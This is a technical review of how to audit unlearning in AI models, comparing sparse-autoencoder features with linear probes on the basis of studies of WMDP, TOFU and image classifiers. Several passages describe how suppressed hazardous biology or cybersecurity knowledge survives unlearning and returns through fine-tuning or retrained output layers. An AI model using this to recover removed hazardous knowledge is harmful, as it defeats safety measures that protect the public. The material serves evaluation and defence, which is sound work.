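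It's also unclear what the model lost. At the chosen setting, it got the bat question wrong in 19 of the 24 orders of the answer options. Five right answers is close to the six expected from guessing, but a model that was guessing shouldn't be almost certain of option C. The researchers point out that an intervention might destroy knowledge or replace a correct answer with a wrong one, which are very different results.

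The result at zero matters most to an auditor because the model kept its correct answer with the feature completely off. Finding the same feature off in an unlearned model would therefore not show that the model had lost the answer. The model may have used other features, or information that earlier layers had already passed to other tokens. It may never have needed this feature for the question.

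This was an early study, and Muhamed and colleagues later got better results by selecting features differently and intervening only on inputs that a classifier flags. But clamping features while a model runs leaves its weights unchanged, so removing the clamp restores the original model with all its knowledge.

### Understanding French without writing it

A model may retain knowledge even when switching off a feature greatly changes its output. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a 2026 study of Gemma 3, reports that suppressing a single French feature stopped the model from writing French, but the model still understood French and its MMLU performance was intact. The researchers conclude that such interventions affect what the model tends to produce more than what it knows.

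This fits with earlier evidence that language features steer output. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) compared English with Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and French in two Gemma models. Changing one SAE feature at one layer switched the output language up to 90% of the time.

Suppose a developer tried to make a model unlearn French, and an auditor found that the model no longer wrote French and that its French feature was silent. Both findings would suggest that the knowledge was gone, but the model might still understand a French document and answer questions about it in English. The auditor would need a comprehension test to discover this. Hazardous biology could work similarly, with some features affecting whether the model writes about a topic and others helping it understand the topic. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the comparison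 may not hold because a language is a much broader ability than a set of facts.

The intervention also differs from unlearning because it changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. It shows that a model can keep an ability when a closely related feature is off, but not how often unlearning has this result.

### Evidence outside the dictionary

The knowledge may also be in the reconstruction residual, where no feature describes it. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how language models choose their output language, measures the coverage of an SAE as

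$$1 - \frac{\lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

where $h$ is the activation and $\hat{h}$ the SAE's reconstruction. This limits what any analysis of features can establish. The limit is stricter than the usual error figures suggest, because those use squared lengths. A residual with 10% of an activation's squared length is about 32% as long as the activation itself, so the coverage is only 68%.

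*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* tests whether the residual contains traces of training documents, using detectors trained to tell whether a document was in a model's fine-tuning data. Some detectors received only the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, and others only the residual. On Pythia models, detection was weaker from the reconstruction, and the detectors recovered much of the lost signal from the residual. Detection also worked better from the residual than from the reconstruction across ten combinations of models and SAEs, from six architecture families. Differences in text length, word choice or activation size did not explain the result, nor did chance patterns in the labels.

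None of these models had gone through unlearning. A trace that a document was in the training data also doesn't show that the model can answer questions about its contents. Still, the trace could matter for a privacy request, and an auditor who looked only at features could miss it.

A bigger dictionary would probably recover part of the residual. A summary by IAIFI, a US research institute for AI and physics, describes one portion as features that the SAE hasn't found yet, which larger SAEs should eventually capture. The other portion may not consist of separate directions. It could include circular representations, like those a model might use for the days of the week. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2025), the paper behind that summary, reports that this second portion contains fewer undiscovered features and that SAEs trained on it do worse. An auditor therefore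 can't assume that a large enough dictionary would describe everything the model knows.

Suppressed WMDP biology answers can also return while the chosen features stay quiet, as *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* found in June 2026.

### A signal below the threshold

A feature is silent whenever the encoder's value for it is below its threshold, but that value can still vary with the topic. Suppose a virus feature has a threshold of 3, and after unlearning its value is 2.5 on virus text and 0.5 on other text. The feature is off on both, but the values still differ enough to tell the two kinds of text apart. An auditor can check for this by reading the encoder's values before the threshold is applied.

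Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this effect in a network small enough to trace every signal. It compresses 16 inputs into four numbers and then tries to rebuild the inputs. With so little room, inputs have to share directions. The researchers placed two of them, A and B, in opposite directions on the same axis, so that their combined contribution is proportional to

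$$x_B - x_A.$$

If A has strength 0.3 and B is absent, the value on the shared axis is −0.3. If A has strength 0.6 and B has strength 0.3, the value is also −0.3. The network can't distinguish these cases using that axis, so an output for B could stay off even though B is present. Deleting the axis to remove B would also remove A.

The researchers then trained 100 such networks to stop reporting B, changing only the weights and biases that produce the outputs. They measured suppression by the probability that B's output is higher on a random input with B than on one without it, where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.505 after suppression, but restoring a single number, the bias of B's output, raised it to 0.815. The signal had therefore stayed in the network, partly hidden by the output's threshold. At a cutoff that gave about 1% false alarms, the repaired output detected B in 35.5% of the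 inputs that contained it.

A stronger output alone would not have shown this. In another test, replacing B's output with the absolute value of the hidden signal made the output much larger, but the score fell to 0.159, well below chance, because the output now responded more strongly to A than to B. A stronger output could also be misleading in restoration tests on real models.

When training could also change how the network stores its inputs, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, about 1% of its original value. Restoring the bias no longer helped, but a flexible classifier trained on the four stored numbers still detected B with a score of 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. Adding a little random noise reduced the score to about 0.5. B was therefore very faint in these networks but not entirely gone.

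Much the same happened in networks that the researchers first trained to suppress B and then trained only on the other 15 outputs. B was unrelated to those inputs, so any trace of it made their reconstruction slightly worse. The researchers show in a simplified version of the network that this extra error grows with the square of B's contribution, so training for accuracy on the other outputs shrinks that contribution. A weak feature may therefore be a side effect of training on the retain set. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that language models work the same way.

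### When suppression disables the replies

Feature activity can also drop because the model has stopped working properly. When Seo and Kim trained LLaDA-8B to suppress the directions of selected cybersecurity features, they got mostly empty replies. They used 64 features at each of three layers and repeated the training with two kinds of random directions. The table shows one of the stronger settings. Its last column gives the median combined probability the model assigned to the letters A to D on a sample of 100 cybersecurity questions.

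| Directions suppressed | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Empty replies | Probability of A to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 64.6% | 0% | 98.0% |
| Random directions | 32.4% | 62.2% | 90% | 0.4% |
| Random SAE features | 30.2% | 61.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Selected SAE features | 26.8% | 60.3% | 91% | 0.2% |

The selected features had the largest effect on the cybersecurity score, but they also did the most harm to general knowledge. A fair comparison therefore needs settings with almost the same MMLU score. At about 62.7% on MMLU, the cybersecurity score was 34.2% with the selected features and 35.4% with random directions. Seo and Kim's interval for this difference includes zero, and they chose this pair of settings after seeing the test results. As with weaker suppression, this is little evidence that the selected features target cybersecurity better than random directions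 do.

The last column helps explain the empty replies. The scores depend only on which of the four letters the model ranks highest, but after suppression the model was very unlikely to write any of them. During training, one part of the loss kept the relative probabilities of the letters stable on MMLU questions, but nothing kept their total probability high. Seo and Kim suggest this may have contributed to the collapse. MMLU scores use the same ranking of letters, so a fairly normal MMLU score doesn't show that the model can still write an answer.

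On the questions with empty replies, the model's ranking of the letters was about as accurate as guessing. The knowledge may be gone, or the model may be too badly disrupted to use it. The scores can't distinguish between these, and silent features wouldn't either, because the training reduced the signal along those features' directions.

Seo and Kim also show how a feature can respond mostly to forgotten material even when activations along its direction are larger on other text. Suppose the activations along the feature's direction are 2 on cybersecurity text and −3 on ordinary text. The feature fires only on the cybersecurity text, because the SAE sets negative values to zero. But the squared sizes are 4 and 9, so training that shrinks the squared size will push harder on the activations from ordinary text.

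They found signs of the same mismatch in the original LLaDA, which they measured early, midway and late in the rounds in which it fills in masked words. The selected features were more active on cybersecurity text at all three points, but the squared size along their directions was larger on ordinary text early and midway, and larger on cybersecurity text only at the late point.

### Four possible combinations

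| | Knowledge still in the model | Knowledge gone |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | The model processes the material as before, but a later step keeps the answer from appearing. This happened when image classifiers with unchanged features received a new output layer that had never seen the forgotten classes. | The feature responds to the subject or wording of the text. A model that never learned the answers could show the same activity, so the auditor needs such a model, or a substitute for one, as a baseline. |
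| Feature silent | The model uses other features, or the signal is below the threshold or in the residual. Gemma 3 could still understand French with its French feature suppressed. | Unlearning has removed the material, and the feature has lost its response along with it. General damage can produce the same reading, so the auditor also needs to check that the model still writes sensible answers on other subjects. |

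## Do feature audits find more than linear probes?

On present evidence, feature audits usually find less than linear probes. In language models, a linear probe trained for a particular question tends to detect the answer at least as well as SAE features do, and often better. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods as detectors of leftover knowledge on the same unlearned language models, so the evidence comes from ordinary classification tasks, tests of probes alone, and one comparison on edited image generators. Features have other uses, such as showing an auditor which part of a topic remains.

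### Two ways to read an activation

A linear probe and an SAE feature both measure the activation along a direction. They differ in where that direction comes from.

| | Linear probe | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Labelled activations, usually from the unlearned model | A large stock of unlabelled activations, usually from the original model |
| Labels needed | Examples of each answer, for every new question | None to train the SAE, some to choose the features |
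| What it can miss | Information stored in a form that a weighted sum can't read, and anything the labels don't ask about | Signals in the reconstruction residual, below a threshold, or in features nobody selected |
| Meaning of a positive result | Someone with labelled examples can predict the property from the activations | The activations still point partly along a direction that the original model used |

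A probe can be trained on the unlearned model's own activations. In the toy case where unlearning moved the virus signal to a different entry, the virus feature stopped activating, but a probe trained on the new activations would easily find the signal.

A linear probe's flexibility makes it easy to overfit. If activations have 4,096 entries and the auditor has 30 labelled texts, an unrestricted probe can reproduce any labels, even random ones. With a single feature, the auditor can adjust only a threshold. Choosing among many features also risks overfitting, but less than training an unrestricted probe does. If a dictionary has 131,072 features and each fires at random on half of all texts, about 128 features would match all ten labels in a set of ten texts by luck. With 30 texts, the chance that even one feature would match all the labels is about 1 in 8,000.

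### Ordinary classification tasks

The largest comparison is by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and used activations from Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two answers and trained a classifier on those. They compared these classifiers with methods that used the whole activation, ranging from logistic regression, the standard linear probe, to small neural networks.

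They then considered a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one that scores best on validation data and applies it to new test data. With plenty of balanced data, this person would have chosen an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 datasets. Including SAE classifiers among the methods slightly lowered the average test score.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected features to help more when data were poor, because using a few meaningful features leaves less room for overfitting. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as 5%, and in another test flipped up to half of the labels. The features had no meaningful average advantage in any of these conditions. This matters for audits because labelled examples of forgotten knowledge are often scarce.

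The features also tended to do worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On French translations, its AUC was 0.64, and it did not activate on the French phrase. An auditor who chose features using English text could miss knowledge the model still shows in French.

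Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline can produce a small advantage for SAE classifiers like the one an earlier study had found. When SAE classifiers and ordinary probes both used only the last token of each text, the SAE classifiers did better on 2.2% of datasets. Using each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also combined tokens effectively. An auditor who pools features over whole passages should compare them with a probe that also draws on whole passages.

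Features did better than linear probes in one test where some labels were wrong. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a panel of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, a single feature matched the panel's judgments considerably more often than a logistic regression probe did. The probe had learned from the faulty labels, which didn't affect the feature's direction because it was already fixed.

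Features can also reveal what a classifier depends on. One feature that separated AI-written from human text responded mainly to punctuation, because the AI passages more often ended in a period and the human ones in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues reached the same conclusion by running an ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text. Features were more convenient here because websites such as Neuronpedia already list the text that activates them. Forget and retain sets can differ in equally trivial ways, so an auditor should check for such differences with either method.

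### Transfer to new kinds of question

Testing whether a model can tell that it knows an answer is closer to what an unlearning audit does. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features of "answerability" in the chat version of Gemma 2 in their paper *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*. They selected features using 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which some passages don't contain the answer. At layer 31, the best single features classified about 80% of new SQuAD questions correctly, and linear probes about 90%.

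Both the features and the probe gave erratic results on other datasets. Several features and the probe did well on equations where a variable might be missing. A few features did well on questions about people's ages, which the model can answer only if it has information about the person, but the probe did badly. The features did poorly on a set of yes-or-no questions. Combining more features raised accuracy on SQuAD but did no better than the best single feature on the other datasets.

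At layer 20, the selected features mostly failed on the questions about people, although the same dictionary contained other features that worked. The usual selection procedure missed them because it used only SQuAD. An auditor who selects features on research abstracts, then tests them on exam questions, could make the same mistake and would have no sign that better features existed.

### Tests of the dictionary itself

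Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, ran eight tests on more than 200 SAEs. Two of the tests are directly relevant to audits.

The sparse probing test trains a classifier on only the feature most relevant to a concept, across 35 tasks such as recognizing a profession from a biography. A classifier given individual entries of the raw activation reached 65% accuracy, and every SAE clearly beat it, so features isolate concepts better than raw entries do. But an ordinary linear probe combines all the entries and is a much stronger baseline.

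Targeted probe perturbation checks how much of a concept a group of features captures. Karvonen and colleagues train a probe for each of several classes, set the features most relevant to one class to zero, and measure how much each probe's accuracy falls. Ideally, only the probe for that class gets worse. An auditor could run this test on the original model before relying on a group of virus features. If a virus probe still works with those features at zero, the group leaves out much of the information the probe can use.

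The results also show that low reconstruction error is a poor reason to choose one dictionary over another for an audit. Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained to rebuild the activation even from small parts of the dictionary, did best on five of the eight tests at the usual sparsity, though they rebuilt activations less accurately than some other types. With most other designs, larger dictionaries separated concepts less cleanly.

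SAEBench's unlearning test measures how well clamping features suppresses WMDP biology answers without lowering MMLU scores. A sparse autoencoder could do well on this test and still detect leftover knowledge poorly.

### Results from 2026 on why features fall short

Tests on language models can't compare SAE features with the true ones, because nobody knows which features the model really uses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoided this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features packed into 768 dimensions. Linear probes detected the known features with an F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAEs reached about 0.88. The features were simple directions by construction, so noise in language-model tests can't fully explain the gap between probes and SAEs. However, each SAE had only 4,096 features, a deliberate choice because real SAEs probably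 also have fewer features than there are concepts to represent.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that linear probes have a serious weakness of their own. Suppose a model has $n$ concepts and $k$ of them are active at once. Leaving out constant factors, the number of activation entries needed to recover them is about

$$k \ln\frac{n}{k} \ \text{ with a nonlinear method}, \qquad \frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{n}{k} \ \text{ with a linear one.}$$

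For a million concepts with 100 active, this gives about 920 and 20,000 entries. A typical activation has 4,096 entries, which is between the two, so it could contain a concept that no linear probe reads reliably. A probe may still do well on familiar data but fail when concepts occur in new combinations. In the paper's tests, for example, the training data might pair concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, while the test data pair 1 with 3.

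SAEs are nonlinear, but they also failed on new combinations. To find out why, Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower calculation that searches for the best sparse code for each input separately. This hardly helped when they kept the SAE's own dictionary. With the true dictionary, it recovered the concepts almost perfectly, so the main problem was that the SAE had learned the wrong directions.

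On real activations, the slower calculation with a learned dictionary beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets for Gemma 2 2B. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, it also beat probes on the raw activations. Better dictionaries could therefore narrow or reverse the gap between SAE features and probes, though a more elaborate encoder isn't enough by itself. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested an SAE that picks its features one at a time for each input, and it reconstructed activations better but didn't learn the true features.

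### Probes on unlearned language models

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* applies whole-activation probes to five unlearning methods. One probe reads the last hidden layer of the original model and another reads the same layer of the unlearned model. Both predict whether a question belongs to the forget set, and training pushes them to give the same prediction. If $Y$ is membership in the forget set, the residual knowledge is

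$$I_{\cap} = H(Y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(H_1 + H_2\right),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about membership before reading anything and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the two probes' prediction errors, measured as cross-entropy. If half of the questions belong to the forget set, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. Two perfect probes would then give a residual of 1 bit, and two that guess would give 0.

The table shows the results on TOFU, the dataset about invented authors. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO.

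| Method | Llama 8B | Gemma 9B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.41 bits | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Gradient difference | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| NPO | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| SimNPO | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Retraining on the retain set | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Attacks were more successful on models with more residual knowledge. For an attack that fine-tunes the model on a few harmless examples, the correlation between residual knowledge and attack success was 0.60, 0.65 and 0.71 in the three model families. A standard test of whether a text was in the training data correlated less strongly with attack success, at 0.41, 0.39 and 0.51. No study of SAE features in unlearned language models seems to report a comparable check against attack success.

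These probes detect membership, which is very different from a fact such as the title of an author's book. The near-zero score for retraining is also a little surprising. The retrained model has learned about only one group of authors, and every question names its author, so one might expect a probe to tell the groups apart. Because the estimate is a lower bound, a high score is good evidence that information remains, but a low score doesn't prove that it was removed.

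The low scores for RMU need careful interpretation. Li and colleagues had also found almost no knowledge in RMU models when they used a linear probe to pick the correct option on WMDP questions. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether they could get written answers from an unlearned model. At each layer, they trained a new output layer on 80% of the questions the model was meant to forget and had it write answers to the rest.

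On WMDP biology, the new output layer recovered more knowledge from the RMU model than from models unlearned with NPO or SimNPO, although RMU had the lowest multiple-choice score of the three (31.2%, against 42.5% and 41.6%). Like a linear probe, the new output layer takes weighted sums of the activation's entries, so much of the difference between their results probably comes from what each had to predict. A probe's failure to find the right letter may be weak evidence that the model can no longer produce the answer.

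Reisizadeh and colleagues compare these scores with the models' own outputs. A model that never learned the material would be a better comparison, because the output layer may learn plausible answers from the 80% of questions used to train it. In one of their examples, an NPO model wrongly dates a party to 2004, while the output layer trained on layer 28 gives the correct year, 2005, but that could be a lucky guess.

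Relearning is a more independent check, and the studies disagree about RMU. After Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned copies of Llama 3.2 1B on a small part of TOFU's forget set, the RMU model scored 26.4% on the forgotten questions, SimNPO 22.4% and NPO 20.4%. The information-decomposition study ranks the three methods in the opposite order, with RMU retaining the least knowledge. It used larger models and a different attack, so both rankings may be correct, but a low residual-knowledge score is weak evidence that RMU removed the knowledge.

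### Probes on image classifiers

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, show most clearly why a probe needs a never-trained reference. They unlearned whole classes from image classifiers, froze everything below the last layer, and trained a new last layer on all the classes, including the forgotten ones. The table gives the new layer's accuracy on the forgotten classes. Before it was trained, the unlearned models in the table correctly classified at most 5.5% of the pictures from those classes.

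| Method | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 1 class | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 94.0% | 75.0% | 66.1% |
| Retraining from scratch | 77.4% | 85.2% | 30.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 54.7% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 56.9% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 56.5% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 57.8% |

The retrained networks in the second row started from random weights and had never received a picture of the class. Their features for other classes were still good enough for the new last layer to learn the missing one from labelled examples. On CIFAR-100, the new layer did better on the retrained network than on the original model. Without the second row, every method would seem to have left most of the class in place.

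The results are more mixed when compared with retraining. SalUn and random labels are about 15 percentage points above retraining on CIFAR-10, and all four methods are at least 24 points above it on Tiny-ImageNet, which is good evidence that some knowledge of the forgotten classes remained. On the single CIFAR-100 class, all four are below retraining.

Gao and colleagues trace the suppression to the last layer. Images of a forgotten class still cluster together, but the last layer's weights for that class no longer point towards the cluster. When they restricted the unlearning methods to the last layer, most still reduced accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to zero. The earlier layers were unchanged, so a feature audit and a probe would both detect this kind of suppression easily.

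They also treat a lower probe score as better, even when it falls below the score of a model retrained without the class. On the CIFAR-10 class, the probe scored 77.4% on the retrained model but only 31.2% on one version of their method, which ties each class's output weights to its average activation. A score this low may mean that unlearning has also removed general visual features.

### The comparison on edited image generators

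Shi and colleagues compared SAE features with a linear probe on the same edited Stable Diffusion models. They used the restoration test described earlier, but this time took the directions from several sources. The figures are the shares of test pictures in which the erased concept reappeared, at the blocks that responded most to it, averaged over pairs of concept and erasure method.

| Source of the direction | All 67 pairs | Objects | Styles | Copyrighted material | Nudity |
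|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features chosen by SAE-Audit | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| SAE features chosen by SAeUron's rule | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| SAE features with the largest contrast | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Average difference in activations, no SAE | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Linear probe | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Random SAE features | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

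The sparse features did best overall, and the probe's direction hardly beat random features. For painters' styles, however, the plain average difference did better than any set of features. It brought back the brushwork of Monet, Van Gogh and Kirchner, while the sparse directions mostly failed on the last two. This is probably because a style affects the whole picture and is spread over many features, and each sparse direction uses only ten per block.

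This experiment tests which direction best makes a model draw a concept, but the best direction for detecting that concept can be very different. In an invented example, activations have two independent entries. The concept raises the first by 4 on average and the second by 1, but the variance across pictures is 16 for the first and 0.25 for the second. A linear probe weights each entry by its difference divided by its variance, so it points along (0.25, 4), which is almost entirely in the direction of the second entry.

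| | Average difference | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of pictures with and without the concept, in standard deviations | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Effect of an equally large push | (4, 1) | (0.3, 4.1) |

The probe's direction is twice as good for detecting the concept, but pushing along it barely changes the entry that the concept affects most. So the 0.05 in Shi and colleagues' table isn't evidence that probes are bad at finding leftover knowledge.

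The comparison also somewhat favors the SAE-Audit features. Shi and colleagues chose the size of push that worked best for those features on validation pictures, then used the same size for the average difference and the probe's direction. Those two might have done better with a push of a different size.

### A fair test

A fair test would compare how well the features and the probe predict which unlearned models will recover the forgotten knowledge most easily. TOFU is a practical place to start because it uses profiles of invented authors. A researcher can fine-tune one copy of a model on all the profiles and another on only the profiles to be retained. The second copy takes little compute to make and serves as a reference that was never trained on the profiles to be forgotten.

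The researcher would unlearn the same authors with several methods, at several strengths and from several random seeds. One model should be changed only in its last layer, as a known case of suppression. The researcher would then apply both tools to the same layers and tokens, and use the same labelled examples to choose features and to fit the probe. The labels should concern facts, such as which of two books an author wrote, and not just whether a text is about that author. Training and test questions should cover different facts, so that the probe can't learn the tested answers from its training data.

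Each tool's score for an unlearned model would be its result on that model minus its result on the never-trained one. The researcher would then fine-tune every model on some of the forgotten facts, test it on the others, and again subtract the never-trained model's result. The better audit is the one whose scores predict this recovery more accurately. The test needs many models because a useless measure would rank four models correctly one time in 24, and trying several layers gives it more chances to do so.

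Methods that train on SAE features, such as CRISP, or on probes need separate results. PARS, Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, trains the model so that probes can't recover the answers. After relearning on a dataset of news articles, the PARS model reproduced less of the forgotten text than an NPO model (an overlap score of 26.8 against 41.5). On TOFU, both scored 20.4%. Making knowledge harder to recover with a probe therefore doesn't always make it harder to relearn.

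### Choosing between them

A probe is the better choice when the auditor has a definite question, enough labelled examples and a never-trained model for comparison. It is also safer when the original dictionary may no longer fit the unlearned model. A probe with free-form answers is a useful addition to a multiple-choice one.

Features are more useful than linear probes when the auditor doesn't yet know what to ask. An auditor checking a model for hazardous biology may find that features for vaccines have weakened while those for growing viruses have not. The auditor can then write questions about laboratory methods and train a probe on them. Features also suit restoration tests, where Shi and colleagues found the probe's direction almost useless.

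For an important decision, an auditor should use both methods and investigate any disagreement. If the features are inactive but the probe still outperforms the never-trained reference, the auditor can subtract the selected features' contribution from the activations and retrain the probe to see how much of the signal lies outside them. If the features are active but the probe does no better than the reference, the model may only be recognizing the topic, though a probe trained to predict a different form of answer could still succeed.
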